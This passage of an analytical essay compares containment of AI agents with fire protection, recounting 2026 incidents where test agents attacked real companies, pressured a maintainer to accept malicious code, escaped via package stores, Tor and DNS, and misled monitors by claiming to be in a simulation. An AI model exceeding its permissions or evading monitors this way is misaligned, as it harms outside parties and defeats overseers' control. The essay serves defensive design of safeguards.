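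In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is a strong argument for a passive limit, which would have applied whatever the models believed.

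### Meta and Google

Problems with Irregular's environments also affected two other developers. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in an outside service. Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

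Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the model guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found in public repositories in the other two. Irregular, which had again built the tests, blamed unintended internet access and a fictional company name that matched a real domain.

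Google said that Gemini stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, that it caused no damage, and that its behaviour wasn't misalignment. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, points out that the model stopped only after gaining unauthorised access. He also notes that Google has published no technical report, so there is little to check its account against, and the same is true of Meta's account.

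Three competing developers had relied on the same contractor, and its mistakes affected all of them. Any of them could have checked for the open connection beforehand by trying to load an outside web page from inside the test environment. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet among the precautions that could have prevented its incidents.

### The British test with open internet access

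The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, or otherwise outside the limits of the test.

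In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, though it says that several came close and that preventing harm in those cases depended on people being alert.

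The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour of the alert. This response to the alert was much faster than OpenAI's, but some of the activity had already gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

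The ten runs were about 8% of the 122, but the rate varied greatly by model. They included one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%) and nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21%). These rates are a poor guide to other settings. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

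AISI's sandbox protected the institute's other systems throughout, and the agents didn't try to break out of it. But it wasn't meant to protect anyone on the internet.

### What the missing reviewers would have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic later ran their production safeguards on records of the incidents. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI also says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

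Anthropic's results vary more. The table shows the share of each model's actions in the first three incidents that the reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked.

| Incident | Actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, malicious package | 66% |
| Opus 4.7, company with a similar name | 55% |
| Research model, unrelated systems | 7% |

The low figure may be due to the reviewer's instructions to allow ordinary hacking exercises, which the third incident closely resembled. A second monitor, which reads records afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat its actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

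Tests like these can show that a harmful action left a visible trace and that a particular detector would have recognised it. OpenAI's result suggests that a detector could have recognised much of the dangerous activity from the agents' commands, without waiting for an alarm elsewhere on the network.

Nobody blocked the agents in the recorded runs, so the records don't show what the agents would have done after a first block. Anthropic investigated this by restarting some runs from the moment of a block. Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack on the real company, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. OpenAI reports no comparable experiment with its reviewer. OpenAI's agents were unusually persistent and could pass what they learned to hundreds of others.

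OpenAI also doesn't say how many legitimate actions its reviewer would have flagged. This matters because much of the permitted work in a hacking test looks like an attack. Anthropic doesn't use its reviewer or its hacking filters in such tests because they would flag too much. Its filters would have stopped all three incidents almost at once, but probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. If so, they would have stopped the legitimate tests too.

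Nor does a flag guarantee a response. OpenAI's staff received a correct alarm on 27 June and let the run continue.

Finally, both companies chose these tests after learning what had gone wrong. A detector that detects July's attack in the records may miss the next one, particularly if engineers have since improved the detector with July's attack in mind.

All these results concern efficacy. In the actual tests the reviewers were off, so their effectiveness was zero.

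### Causes and their counterparts in fire

The causes fall into five groups, and most of the incidents had more than one. Only some have an exact counterpart in fire protection.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Counterpart in fire |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw | OpenAI's package store | None |
| Misconfiguration | The open connections in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests | An unsealed hole in a fire wall |
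| Permitted route | The first message board at OpenAI; internet access at AISI | None |
| Missed signal | Anthropic's unwatched test logs | A fire in a room without a detector |
| Signal not acted on | OpenAI on 27 June | People who hear a smoke alarm and stay where they are |

The flaws in Artifactory closely resemble an unsealed hole, because both are latent failures. But fire can pass through a hole as soon as it reaches it, while the flaws let nothing through until an agent discovered how to use them.

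The comparison with fire walls also fits permitted routes poorly, because a fire wall is meant to stop all fire, while a safeguard on a permitted route must allow some uses and block others. OpenAI wanted agents to fetch packages but not to leave each other messages, and the same service and credential allowed both. AISI wanted agents to download tools but not to contact strangers.

The smoke alarm comparison matches the step that failed but may not explain why it failed. OpenAI hasn't said whether earlier false alarms influenced its staff in June, or how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless. Without that number, it is hard to judge how poor the decision was at the time.

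The switched-off reviewers were like a sprinkler system with a closed valve, except that the developers knew they were off. The developers were relying on the barriers to contain the agents in the meantime, but at Anthropic, Meta and Google the barrier had been open all along.

These cases can't show whether passive or active safeguards fail more often because, like the Dutch study of very costly fires, they include only events in which something had already gone badly wrong. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of those runs actually had an open connection, so these figures can't show how often the barrier failed, or how often an agent that found it open went on to do harm.

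## Where agents differ from fire

Someone who wants to plan the containment of agents from fire records could argue like this:

1. Passive and active safeguards both fail at rates that people can measure.
2. Those rates carry over to new cases.
3. When one kind of safeguard fails, the other is hardly more likely to fail than usual.
4. Combining the two kinds therefore reduces the risk by a predictable amount.

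If a wall fails one time in twenty and sprinklers fail one time in ten, both fail together only one time in two hundred, assuming that the failure rates are known, that they will hold in future, and that the failures are independent. For fire, these assumptions are roughly true. Engineers measure sprinkler failures well, though wall failures poorly, and next year's fires will burn much like last year's. A neglected building may have both a shut sprinkler valve and fire doors wedged open, but the fire causes neither. For agents, developers can measure failure rates in tests, but it is much less clear that those rates hold outside the tests or that the failures are independent.

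### Fire doesn't look for the gap

A fire spreads through an unsealed hole if it reaches one, but it doesn't look for holes, whereas an agent may look for them simply to finish its task. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 test tasks, each with a deliberate weakness that would let an agent out of its container. Models also found four unplanned ways out while the tasks were being developed.

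When one gap is closed, an agent may simply find another. OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet within about a day of the July restart. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in the essay *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that in September the company paused training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS to reach a remote chatbot.

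An agent that can search a boundary for gaps has a higher chance of getting through than the failure rate at any single point. Suppose a boundary has 20 places where a gap could be, each with an independent 1% chance of being open. A fire that reaches only one of them has a 1% chance of getting through. An agent that checks all 20 places in the same boundary has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of finding at least one gap.

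Fire safety sometimes has to account for people who want to disable its equipment. A passenger who wants to smoke in an aircraft lavatory, for example, has a reason to disable the smoke detector. US law therefore forbids tampering with the detector and sets heavy fines. These fines can deter a passenger but not an agent, though they might make the agent's operator more careful.

Arson is a closer comparison than accidental fire. An arsonist can light several fires at once, wedge the doors open and shut the sprinkler valve, so the usual success rate of sprinklers is a poor guide to the result. But once the fire is burning, it spreads like any other fire. The arsonist has to find the building's weak points beforehand, whereas an agent can look for new ones after each failed attempt.

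### Repeated attempts

Most buildings never have a second serious fire, so an owner mainly needs to know how sprinklers perform in a single fire. The number of escape attempts matters much more for agents. Marchand and colleagues found that many attempts cost only about a dollar each.

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

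1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table compares this formula with two results from Gray Swan's prompt injection tests. Anthropic reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported those for the earlier Opus 4.5.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
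| Opus 4.7 | roughly 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |

The attempts on Opus 4.7 in the last row may have been independent, because rounding could explain the whole gap. A single-attempt rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts.

Rounding can't explain the gap for Opus 4.5. The most likely reason is that some attacks or situations were much harder than others. If attacks never succeeded in 37% of the test cases and succeeded 7.5% of the time in the rest, the success rate would be 4.7% for a single attempt and 63% after 100 attempts. The same assumption predicts 34% after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. Other patterns might fit as well, and three measurements aren't enough to determine which is right.

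A hundred attempts still raised the success rate against Opus 4.7 at least fiftyfold, so persistence did help attackers. The attacks were also adaptive, so learning from failures may have helped the attackers while being left with the hardest cases worked against them. Cases that withstood these attacks might still fail against a new method or a thousand more attempts.

Repetition also makes temporary gaps more dangerous. In the earlier example, a sprinkler valve was shut by mistake 2.5% of the time, so the sprinklers would be off during about 2.5% of fires. If a network rule is open by mistake for 2.5% of the year, or about nine days, an agent that tries the connection every hour is almost certain to get through.

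### Endurance falls as models improve

A wall's 60-minute fire rating refers to a fixed heating curve, so it means the same thing from year to year. How long a sandbox holds depends on the agent inside it, and developers release more capable models every few months, so a rating based on one model may not apply to later ones.

Researchers expected this problem long before agents were common. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, checked a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of these products would contain an intelligence greater than a human's.

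Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, have since measured how well models escape containers. They told each agent to retrieve a file from outside its container, and ran the container inside a virtual machine so that an agent that escaped was still confined. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 56% of its runs. Claude Mythos Preview, announced less than five months later, succeeded at least once on every task.

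Those two results aren't directly comparable, because one counts single runs and the other counts a task as solved if any run succeeds. Mythos Preview failed in 14 runs. If it made five attempts at each of the 18 tasks, it succeeded in about 84% of its runs, which is a fairer comparison with the 56%. It also had a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per run, 40 times what the older models had. Success generally rises with the budget, so this may explain some of the improvement.

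The tests show that agents quickly find known weaknesses in a sandbox when they exist, and the easiest ones resembled mistakes that people make in practice. The tests don't show how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained sandbox, because Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses on purpose and nobody was watching for an attack.

A separate test used virtual machines, which should be harder to escape than containers. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, whose tester had suspected that the model GPT 5.6-Cyber would escape and was left in no doubt by how often it did and the methods it used. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a current agent with strong hacking skills. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described the virtual machine software in its own products as dependable. The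 two statements concern different setups and may both have been true, but neither establishes whether a virtual machine will contain the next model.

A sandbox's endurance doesn't fall with every new model release. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. But GPT-5.2 stopped before using its whole budget in 92% of its failed runs, so it may have been less persistent rather than less able. Defenders can also raise a sandbox's endurance by repairing flaws and removing features that the agent doesn't need.

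Models have become better at resisting planted instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate of attackers given 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked a browser agent running Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged. The success rate therefore depends on the setting and the safeguards as well as the model.

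Sabin (2026) reports in *Forget the sandbox* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called in October for contained systems with "limits we can test". To be useful, a sandbox test result would have to include the model, its budget and the date. A company would also have to repeat the test before putting a stronger model in the same sandbox.

### Copies share weaknesses and discoveries

A company running 500 agents may be running 500 copies of one model. If an instruction misleads one copy, it will probably mislead many others. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's finding that one model, Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in its test of several models. The nearest equivalent in fire protection is a defective batch of sprinkler heads installed all over a city.

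Even with a defective batch, what happens in one fire doesn't make another more dangerous. At OpenAI, by contrast, an agent that found a useful route or credential could pass it to hundreds of others through the message board, so the first success made later ones easier.

Copies mainly create dependence between agents. The argument from fire also needs passive and active safeguards to fail independently of each other. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose four layers of defence for groups of agents. They make this requirement explicit, saying the layers would be robust enough if their failures were "largely uncorrelated", but someone would still have to show that this condition holds.

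A barrier around an AI agent often protects the monitor as well as the outside world. Babcock and colleagues recommend internal walls partly to stop an AI from switching off its tripwires or learning what they are, so a hole in such a wall could disable the tripwires too. They also warn that disconnecting a computer from the internet does nothing to protect the monitoring system.

A barrier can also interfere with monitoring. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, hindered companies' security software. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

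Investigating an attack can spread it. When Anthropic's staff discussed the prompt from their phishing exercise on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read messages there. They added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Sometimes the dependence helps the defender. The sandbox crashed in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, typically because of the agent's own attack. Marchand and colleagues note that a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent from acting further. An attack on a passive barrier can therefore set off an alarm where quieter misuse of a permitted route would not.

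### Green's essay on sandboxing

Green describes two camps. Security specialists tend to think that AI companies built poor sandboxes and need security teams with the authority to overrule researchers. Alignment researchers tend to think that a sufficiently intelligent agent will get past any sandbox, so developers have to make agents that don't want to do harm.

He sides with the security specialists about the past. He thinks that until at least the summer of 2026 OpenAI effectively had no security team with clear authority over training and test runs. Its failures therefore don't show whether the main problem was the models or the poor infrastructure, or how often competent containment would fail.

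But Green doesn't think better sandboxes would be enough, because agents need information to be useful. He compares a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, where visitors and packages come and go. The walls force everything through the gate, but a guard still has to inspect what passes. Agents produce too much data for people to read, so the guard will be another model, probably a cheaper and less capable one. If developers can't build models they trust, they can't trust the guard either, so Green concludes that a guarded sandbox is another version of the alignment problem.

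He also points to evidence that guards can be misled. METR's reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read records of the attack on Hugging Face, and noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

The prison argument is convincing for traffic that somebody has to understand before deciding whether it is harmful, such as an email or a piece of code. It is less convincing for traffic that a fixed rule can handle, because a refund cap or a proxy that rejects requests without the right session token doesn't need to be as intelligent as the agent. The importance of the guard model therefore depends on the agent's job, and Green probably goes too far in calling sandboxes only a very small part of the solution.

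Green's greatest worry is that agents are too obedient. One OpenAI agent had judged the attack on Hugging Face unethical, but changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Green imagines a planted instruction that makes an AI personal assistant do something harmful and pass the instruction on by email or in shared documents. This would create a worm even though every agent stayed inside its own sandbox. OpenAI has found that models will pass on self-copying instructions, but Green knew of no such worm outside tests.

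A cap on messages to new recipients might slow this kind of worm, as the virus throttle slowed Nimda. The cap would do little against a worm that sent a few messages a day to people the user already wrote to.

### The claim that containment is uncomputable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

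Suppose a procedure called Harm(R, D) could always tell whether running program R on data D would harm people. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step. So Harm could be used to tell whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can tell this for every T, so Harm can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no procedure could always predict whether it would do harm.

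One reply is that engineers don't need a procedure that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, points out that anyone can predict what a program will do if it just prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. CSER adds that developers could design an advanced AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is very sceptical of containment, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

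That reply helps little with coding agents, whose job includes writing and running new programs. A stronger reply is that a boundary can work without any prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would be a perfect active safeguard, with no misses or false alarms. A sandbox has a simpler task. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes it as defining and enforcing what a program may do. A sandbox can block every address not on an approved list, though this also blocks some harmless requests.

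The same distinction applies to Turing's halting problem. Nobody can write a program that predicts whether every other program will stop, but a simple timer can stop any of them after an hour. The proof itself relies on a boundary of this kind. It assumes that running T can't hurt anyone because T is isolated from the outside world.

The theorem rules out a perfect monitor for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods can still be useful, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. Today's monitors miss far more than that, so computability does not currently limit them.

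The reply about boundaries also doesn't prove that any particular sandbox is safe. The sandbox's software may have flaws, and the agent may do harm through a channel it is allowed to use. If an agent may send emails, deciding whether a particular email will hurt somebody again requires a prediction, which the sandbox can avoid only by blocking all emails.

### What carries over from fire

The percentages from fire safety should not be used in calculations about agents. Sprinklers operate in 92% of American fires large enough to trigger them, but an agent, unlike a fire, can probe a safeguard repeatedly and learn from earlier attempts. Combining passive and active safeguards may still greatly reduce the risk from agents, but developers will have to measure that reduction on agents and keep measuring it.

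The types of failure are more likely to carry over, because many of them come from the people who look after a safeguard. People exempt a command from a sandbox, leave a monitor off or stop reading alerts for much the same reasons they leave a cable hole unsealed, a valve shut or a smoke alarm disconnected. The 2026 incidents included open connections that nobody had checked and staff who let the test continue after an alarm. But there are only a few such cases, and anyone who looks for resemblances afterwards is likely to find some.

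The same remedies may work for agents too, but with more frequent checks. Checking a sprinkler valve monthly is usually enough because a fire is unlikely to start in the few weeks before somebody finds that the valve was left shut. An agent may find an open connection within hours, so its operator needs to test the boundary before and during every run.

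## How the two kinds should be combined

Fire engineers' method of combining two safeguards works with any failure rates, so it can be used for agents even though the rates from real fires don't apply to them. It shows how much a second safeguard adds, and how much of that benefit can be lost if both share a weakness.

### Event trees and shared causes

An event tree starts with one event, such as a fire, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that outcome. Suppose an active safeguard fails in 11% of cases, as American sprinklers do, and a passive one in 20% (an illustrative figure). If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.11 × 0.20 = 2.2% of cases.

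Now suppose one shared cause disables both in 2% of cases, while each safeguard still fails as often overall. The active safeguard then fails for its own reasons in 9% of cases and the passive one in 18%, all of them among the other 98%. So

chance that both fail = 0.02 + (0.09 × 0.18) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 3.7%.

| Outcome | Independent failures | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 71.2% | 72.7% |
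| Only the active safeguard works | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| Only the passive safeguard works | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Neither works | 2.2% | 3.7% |

A company that tested each safeguard separately would measure failure rates of 11% and 20% whether or not the safeguards shared a cause of failure, so it wouldn't notice the shared cause. Removing that cause would lower the chance that both fail from 3.7% to 1.7%, whereas halving only the passive safeguard's failure rate would lower it to 2.7%. Adding a third safeguard that fails 20% of the time would lower the original 3.7% to 0.7% if it were independent of the other two, but only to 2.3% if the same cause disabled it as well.

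For agents, the most obvious shared cause of failure is an administrator account that controls both kinds of safeguard. If one account can change the firewall rules and silence the alarms, an agent that steals it defeats both. A single network path creates the same risk, because an agent that takes it over may get out through it and block the monitor's alerts. Using one model both to act and to review is another shared cause, because a planted instruction that works on the agent may also work on the reviewer. Raftari warns that several layers of defence add little when they all depend on the same service or credential.

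Some shared causes of failure develop slowly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses public documents to model a typical AI company that runs coding agents on its own systems. In this model, a single set of company policies determines what the agent may do, how carefully people review its code and when the monitor raises an alarm. Over months, staff grant exceptions to the permission rules and drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while reviewers face more and more code. Each change may be reasonable, but they weaken the safeguards at once and for the same reasons. Replacing the agent's AI model with a stronger one can have a similar effect overnight, since the monitors were tuned to its predecessor. The paper doesn't confirm that this drift is happening at any company, which would take internal data.

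### Endurance, detection and response

A safe doesn't have to resist a burglar for ever, only until the police arrive. The general rule is

endurance time > detection time + response time.

In the 1990s the security writer Winn Schwartau applied this rule to computer networks under the name "time-based security".

Detection time starts when the attack on the barrier begins. If a safe's only alarm is inside it, the alarm goes off after the burglar has opened the door, so the time spent breaking in gives the owner no extra time to respond. A sandbox has the same problem if its monitor covers only what comes out of it.

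The refund agent shows how the rule works with a rate cap. Suppose the company holds every refund for an hour before paying it and, as in the earlier hypothetical example, takes 72 minutes to detect and stop a hijacked agent. The hold is 12 minutes too short, so the attacker keeps the refunds issued in the first 12 minutes. The original bucket allows at most 20 + 10 × 12 = 140 refunds in that time, worth $7,000. The tighter bucket allows 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 18, worth $900. A two-hour hold would prevent the loss, as long as whoever stops the agent also cancels the pending refunds.

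The company still needs the cap with a two-hour hold, because the stop may come late or not at all. The chain in that example worked only 67% of the time. When OpenAI's alarm sounded on 19 July, staff took 5 hours 34 minutes to begin stopping the test runs. With that delay and a two-hour hold, the original bucket would let through 2,160 refunds, worth $108,000, and the tighter one would let through 119, worth $5,950.

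A hold on refunds lasts a known length of time, because even a very capable agent can't shorten it without access to the queue. Nobody knows how long a sandbox will contain the next model. When setting a cap, a cautious company would therefore rely on the hold and assume that the sandbox fails immediately.

Average times can mislead, so Raftari recommends comparing the shortest time in which an agent has been able to do harm with the time it takes to raise an alert and stop the agent under realistic conditions, including when many agents are running. If the harm is faster, the check has to come before the action. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a stop order can arrive too late even when everyone follows the procedure correctly. They note that both Anthropic and OpenAI had described monitoring their internal coding agents only after a session ended, by which time the company may already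 have added the agent's code to its own. In such a system, detection time includes the rest of the session after the harmful action.

### Weaker walls in exchange for sprinklers

A company with two safeguards may be tempted to weaken one because the other is good. Builders have argued for decades about this trade-off in fire safety. American building codes let them use less fire-resistant construction, or put up larger buildings, if they install sprinklers.

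In *Clarifying The Issue of Fire Protection Balance*, Licht objects to these exchanges, which the industry calls trade-offs. He was technical director of the Alliance for Fire and Smoke Containment and Control, a trade association for makers and installers of passive protection. He mainly criticizes two national model codes that appeared around 2000 and drew on earlier regional codes. One regional code had required fire walls to last four hours, and the new codes reduced this to two or three hours in most cases. Another had let sprinklers justify either a taller building or a larger floor area, and the new codes allowed both. He estimated the saving at 2% to 5% of the cost of new commercial buildings.

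Licht wants "balanced" protection, in which sprinklers, alarms and fire-resistant construction back each other up. He argues that a single cause can make all the sprinklers fail. An arsonist can shut off the water, and in 2001 a manufacturer had to offer replacements for about 35 million sprinkler heads with suspect seals. He concedes that fire doors and seals fail too, and that both kinds of protection need constant inspection.

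The argument soon centered on how often sprinklers fail. In *Reliability of Automatic Sprinkler Systems*, a paper commissioned by the passive-protection side, Koffel calculated that sprinklers failed to operate in one in six fires large enough to trigger them. Adjusting for unreported fires and buildings with only partial coverage lowered the rate to one in ten, but Koffel acknowledged that the data did not statistically support those adjustments. The latest failure rate from NFPA is 8%, about half of Koffel's unadjusted rate.

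In *Sprinkler System Reliability*, Schulte (2007), a building-code consultant, replied for the other side. He accused the alliance of continuing to cite a sprinkler failure rate of one in six after Koffel had revised it to one in ten. Since closed valves cause about two-thirds of sprinkler failures, he thought the obvious remedy was to inspect the valves more often. He called looking after a building's many fire doors and seals "just about an impossible task" and thought the campaign for balance was really a way to sell products. He also cited home sprinklers in two American districts, which had failed only once in 214 activations, though he accepted that this didn't disprove the national average.

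Both sides were partly right. The table gives the chance that both safeguards fail, assuming they fail independently. The 6% is roughly the failure rate American sprinklers would have if nobody ever shut them off. The rates for walls are again only illustrative.

| | Wall fails 20% of the time | Wall fails 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers fail 11% of the time | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Sprinklers fail 6% of the time | 1.2% | 2.4% |

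Keeping the valves open would almost make up for a wall that fails twice as often, which supports Schulte. Keeping the better wall as well would halve the remaining risk, which supports Licht. Whether the better wall is worth the money depends on its price and the value of what it protects. A code that allows the trade-off without requiring valve inspections has the worst result in the table.

### The 1993 workshop

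To try to settle the matter with evidence, the US Congress had passed a law in 1992 directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to measure how well detection, sprinklers and compartmentation perform, and to determine when a builder could safely reduce or omit one of them. The study could cost at most $1 million, a quarter of it from private sources. *Balanced Design Concepts Workshop* (Bukowski, 1993) collects the papers and notes from the study's planning meeting, which included the concrete, gypsum, sprinkler and alarm industries, among others.

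The participants disagreed about whether a trade-off could ever be acceptable. John Mueller of New York State's fire prevention office wrote that none of the three systems could be eliminated, because redundancy was needed. John Hall of NFPA proposed calculating the answer with a tree of possible outcomes, comparing a building that has a given feature, at its real-world reliability, with one where the feature is missing or weaker. The result would depend on the design and reliability of everything else in the building, so no single rule for trading sprinklers against walls could be right for every building.

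Hall's method needed data on walls, but hardly any existed. NIST noted in its plan that the furnace test was the only available measure of how compartmentation performs. Six years later, a review that Bukowski co-wrote still contained little information on that performance. Meanwhile, the building codes had kept granting trade-offs.

### Relaxing oversight behind a tight perimeter

Anthropic makes the opposite exchange for agents, using a strong passive safeguard to justify a weaker active one. It writes that a tight perimeter "means you can relax oversight", and the sandbox in Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%.

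This exchange gives up very little protection. If a hypothetical sandbox prevented the harm from 80% of dangerous commands, the other 20% would still do harm. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so adding human approval at that rate would lower the figure from 20% to 17.3% (0.20 × 0.864). Real users may do better than the testers, and may pay more attention when they see fewer prompts.

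A barrier justifies dropping checks only for the harms it limits. If a sandbox around a project folder blocks unlisted network addresses, that is a good reason to stop asking about each connection from inside it, but not to stop checking what the agent does to the files in the folder.

Removing approval prompts also depends on the sandbox running. If it fails to start, the prompts should come back automatically, or the agent should not run at all. By default, Claude Code runs the commands anyway, without the sandbox. A company can restore its old oversight of an agent in minutes, whereas thickening a building's finished walls is expensive.

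Finally, a company can treat the extra safety as a reason to give agents more access. Licht complained that builders who installed sprinklers were allowed both weaker walls and bigger buildings, so more could be lost when the sprinklers failed. Companies similarly tend to give more access to agents that behave well, even though the barrier around those agents has not improved.

### How one safeguard can blind or alert the other

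Claude Cowork's virtual machine confines the agent but also hides it from companies' security software. This software monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack, but it can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine, which appears as a single process. Relying on event logs afterwards delays detection.

A sensor inside the virtual machine restores the company's ability to monitor what the agent does there, but an agent that takes control of the machine can interfere with the sensor. A sensor outside the machine is safer from interference but detects less. A company can use both, relying on the inner sensor for detail and the outer one to confirm that the inner one is still reporting. It can also monitor the points where the agent connects to outside systems. Anthropic routes tool calls in its products through proxies that can inspect the results before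 the model reads them.

Active safeguards can also strengthen passive ones, as when an alarm cuts a network link. Participants in the NIST workshop noted that in buildings, detectors make compartmentation more reliable by closing doors, and sprinklers reduce the chance that a wall will have to withstand a severe fire.

A barrier can also make alarms more reliable. In the earlier example, only about 2% of an agent monitor's alarms were real. Suppose the same company plants a false password that no legitimate task needs. If 30 of the 100 harmful actions use it, and 10 of the 999,900 harmless ones use it by accident, 75% of its alarms are real. The false password misses 70 harmful actions, so it can't replace the monitor, but its alarms are reliable enough to justify stopping the agent automatically.

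Ordinary programs constantly try to reach addresses they don't need, so a blocked connection is a much weaker signal than an agent taking control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. Such a takeover happened at OpenAI on 9 July, more than a day before agents obtained Hugging Face's secrets, so a team that treated it as an emergency would have had time to act.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI concluded from the incident that safeguards must be independent of one another, and its plan assumes that an agent may take over a whole machine or service. Its simplest and most decisive step was to remove Artifactory from the agents' research environment. The agents had used this package store to get around every barrier.

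OpenAI now requires risky code to run in virtual machines. Two layers, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster, limit where those machines can connect, and further controls are meant to stop an agent from changing its own network boundary. If the layers are independent, an agent has to defeat both. If the same administrator account could open both, they would give little more protection than one. OpenAI doesn't describe who can change each layer.

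Active containment includes tripwires meant to deceive agents and automated probes that regularly test whether the barriers still work. An agent that crosses a critical security boundary triggers one of the most severe alerts, which reaches staff at any hour. Under the 30-minute rule, staff who still don't know what is happening after 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June they let the run continue.

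The targets of 30 minutes to notify staff and 30 minutes to decide would have met the time condition in July. After agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems, they needed almost 13 hours to gain control across several of its clusters. An hour would be too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, so the plan relies on barriers for harms that fast.

High-risk agents may still use one shared service, which supplies cached web pages, if a task needs it. On 26 May, agents used the web-access service OpenAI had at the time to find six public Hugging Face access tokens and set up a relay to the wider internet. Cached pages are much safer than live access, and OpenAI has tightened its controls. But many agents will depend on this one service, as they once did on Artifactory, so the automated probes should test it especially hard.

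### Official guidance

Governments began to publish advice on agents in 2026. On 1 May, six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). They told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, in a passage quoted by the AI company TinyFish, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This is mainly passive protection, plus the ability to undo damage. In its summary, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, also calls rigorous monitoring and human oversight essential.

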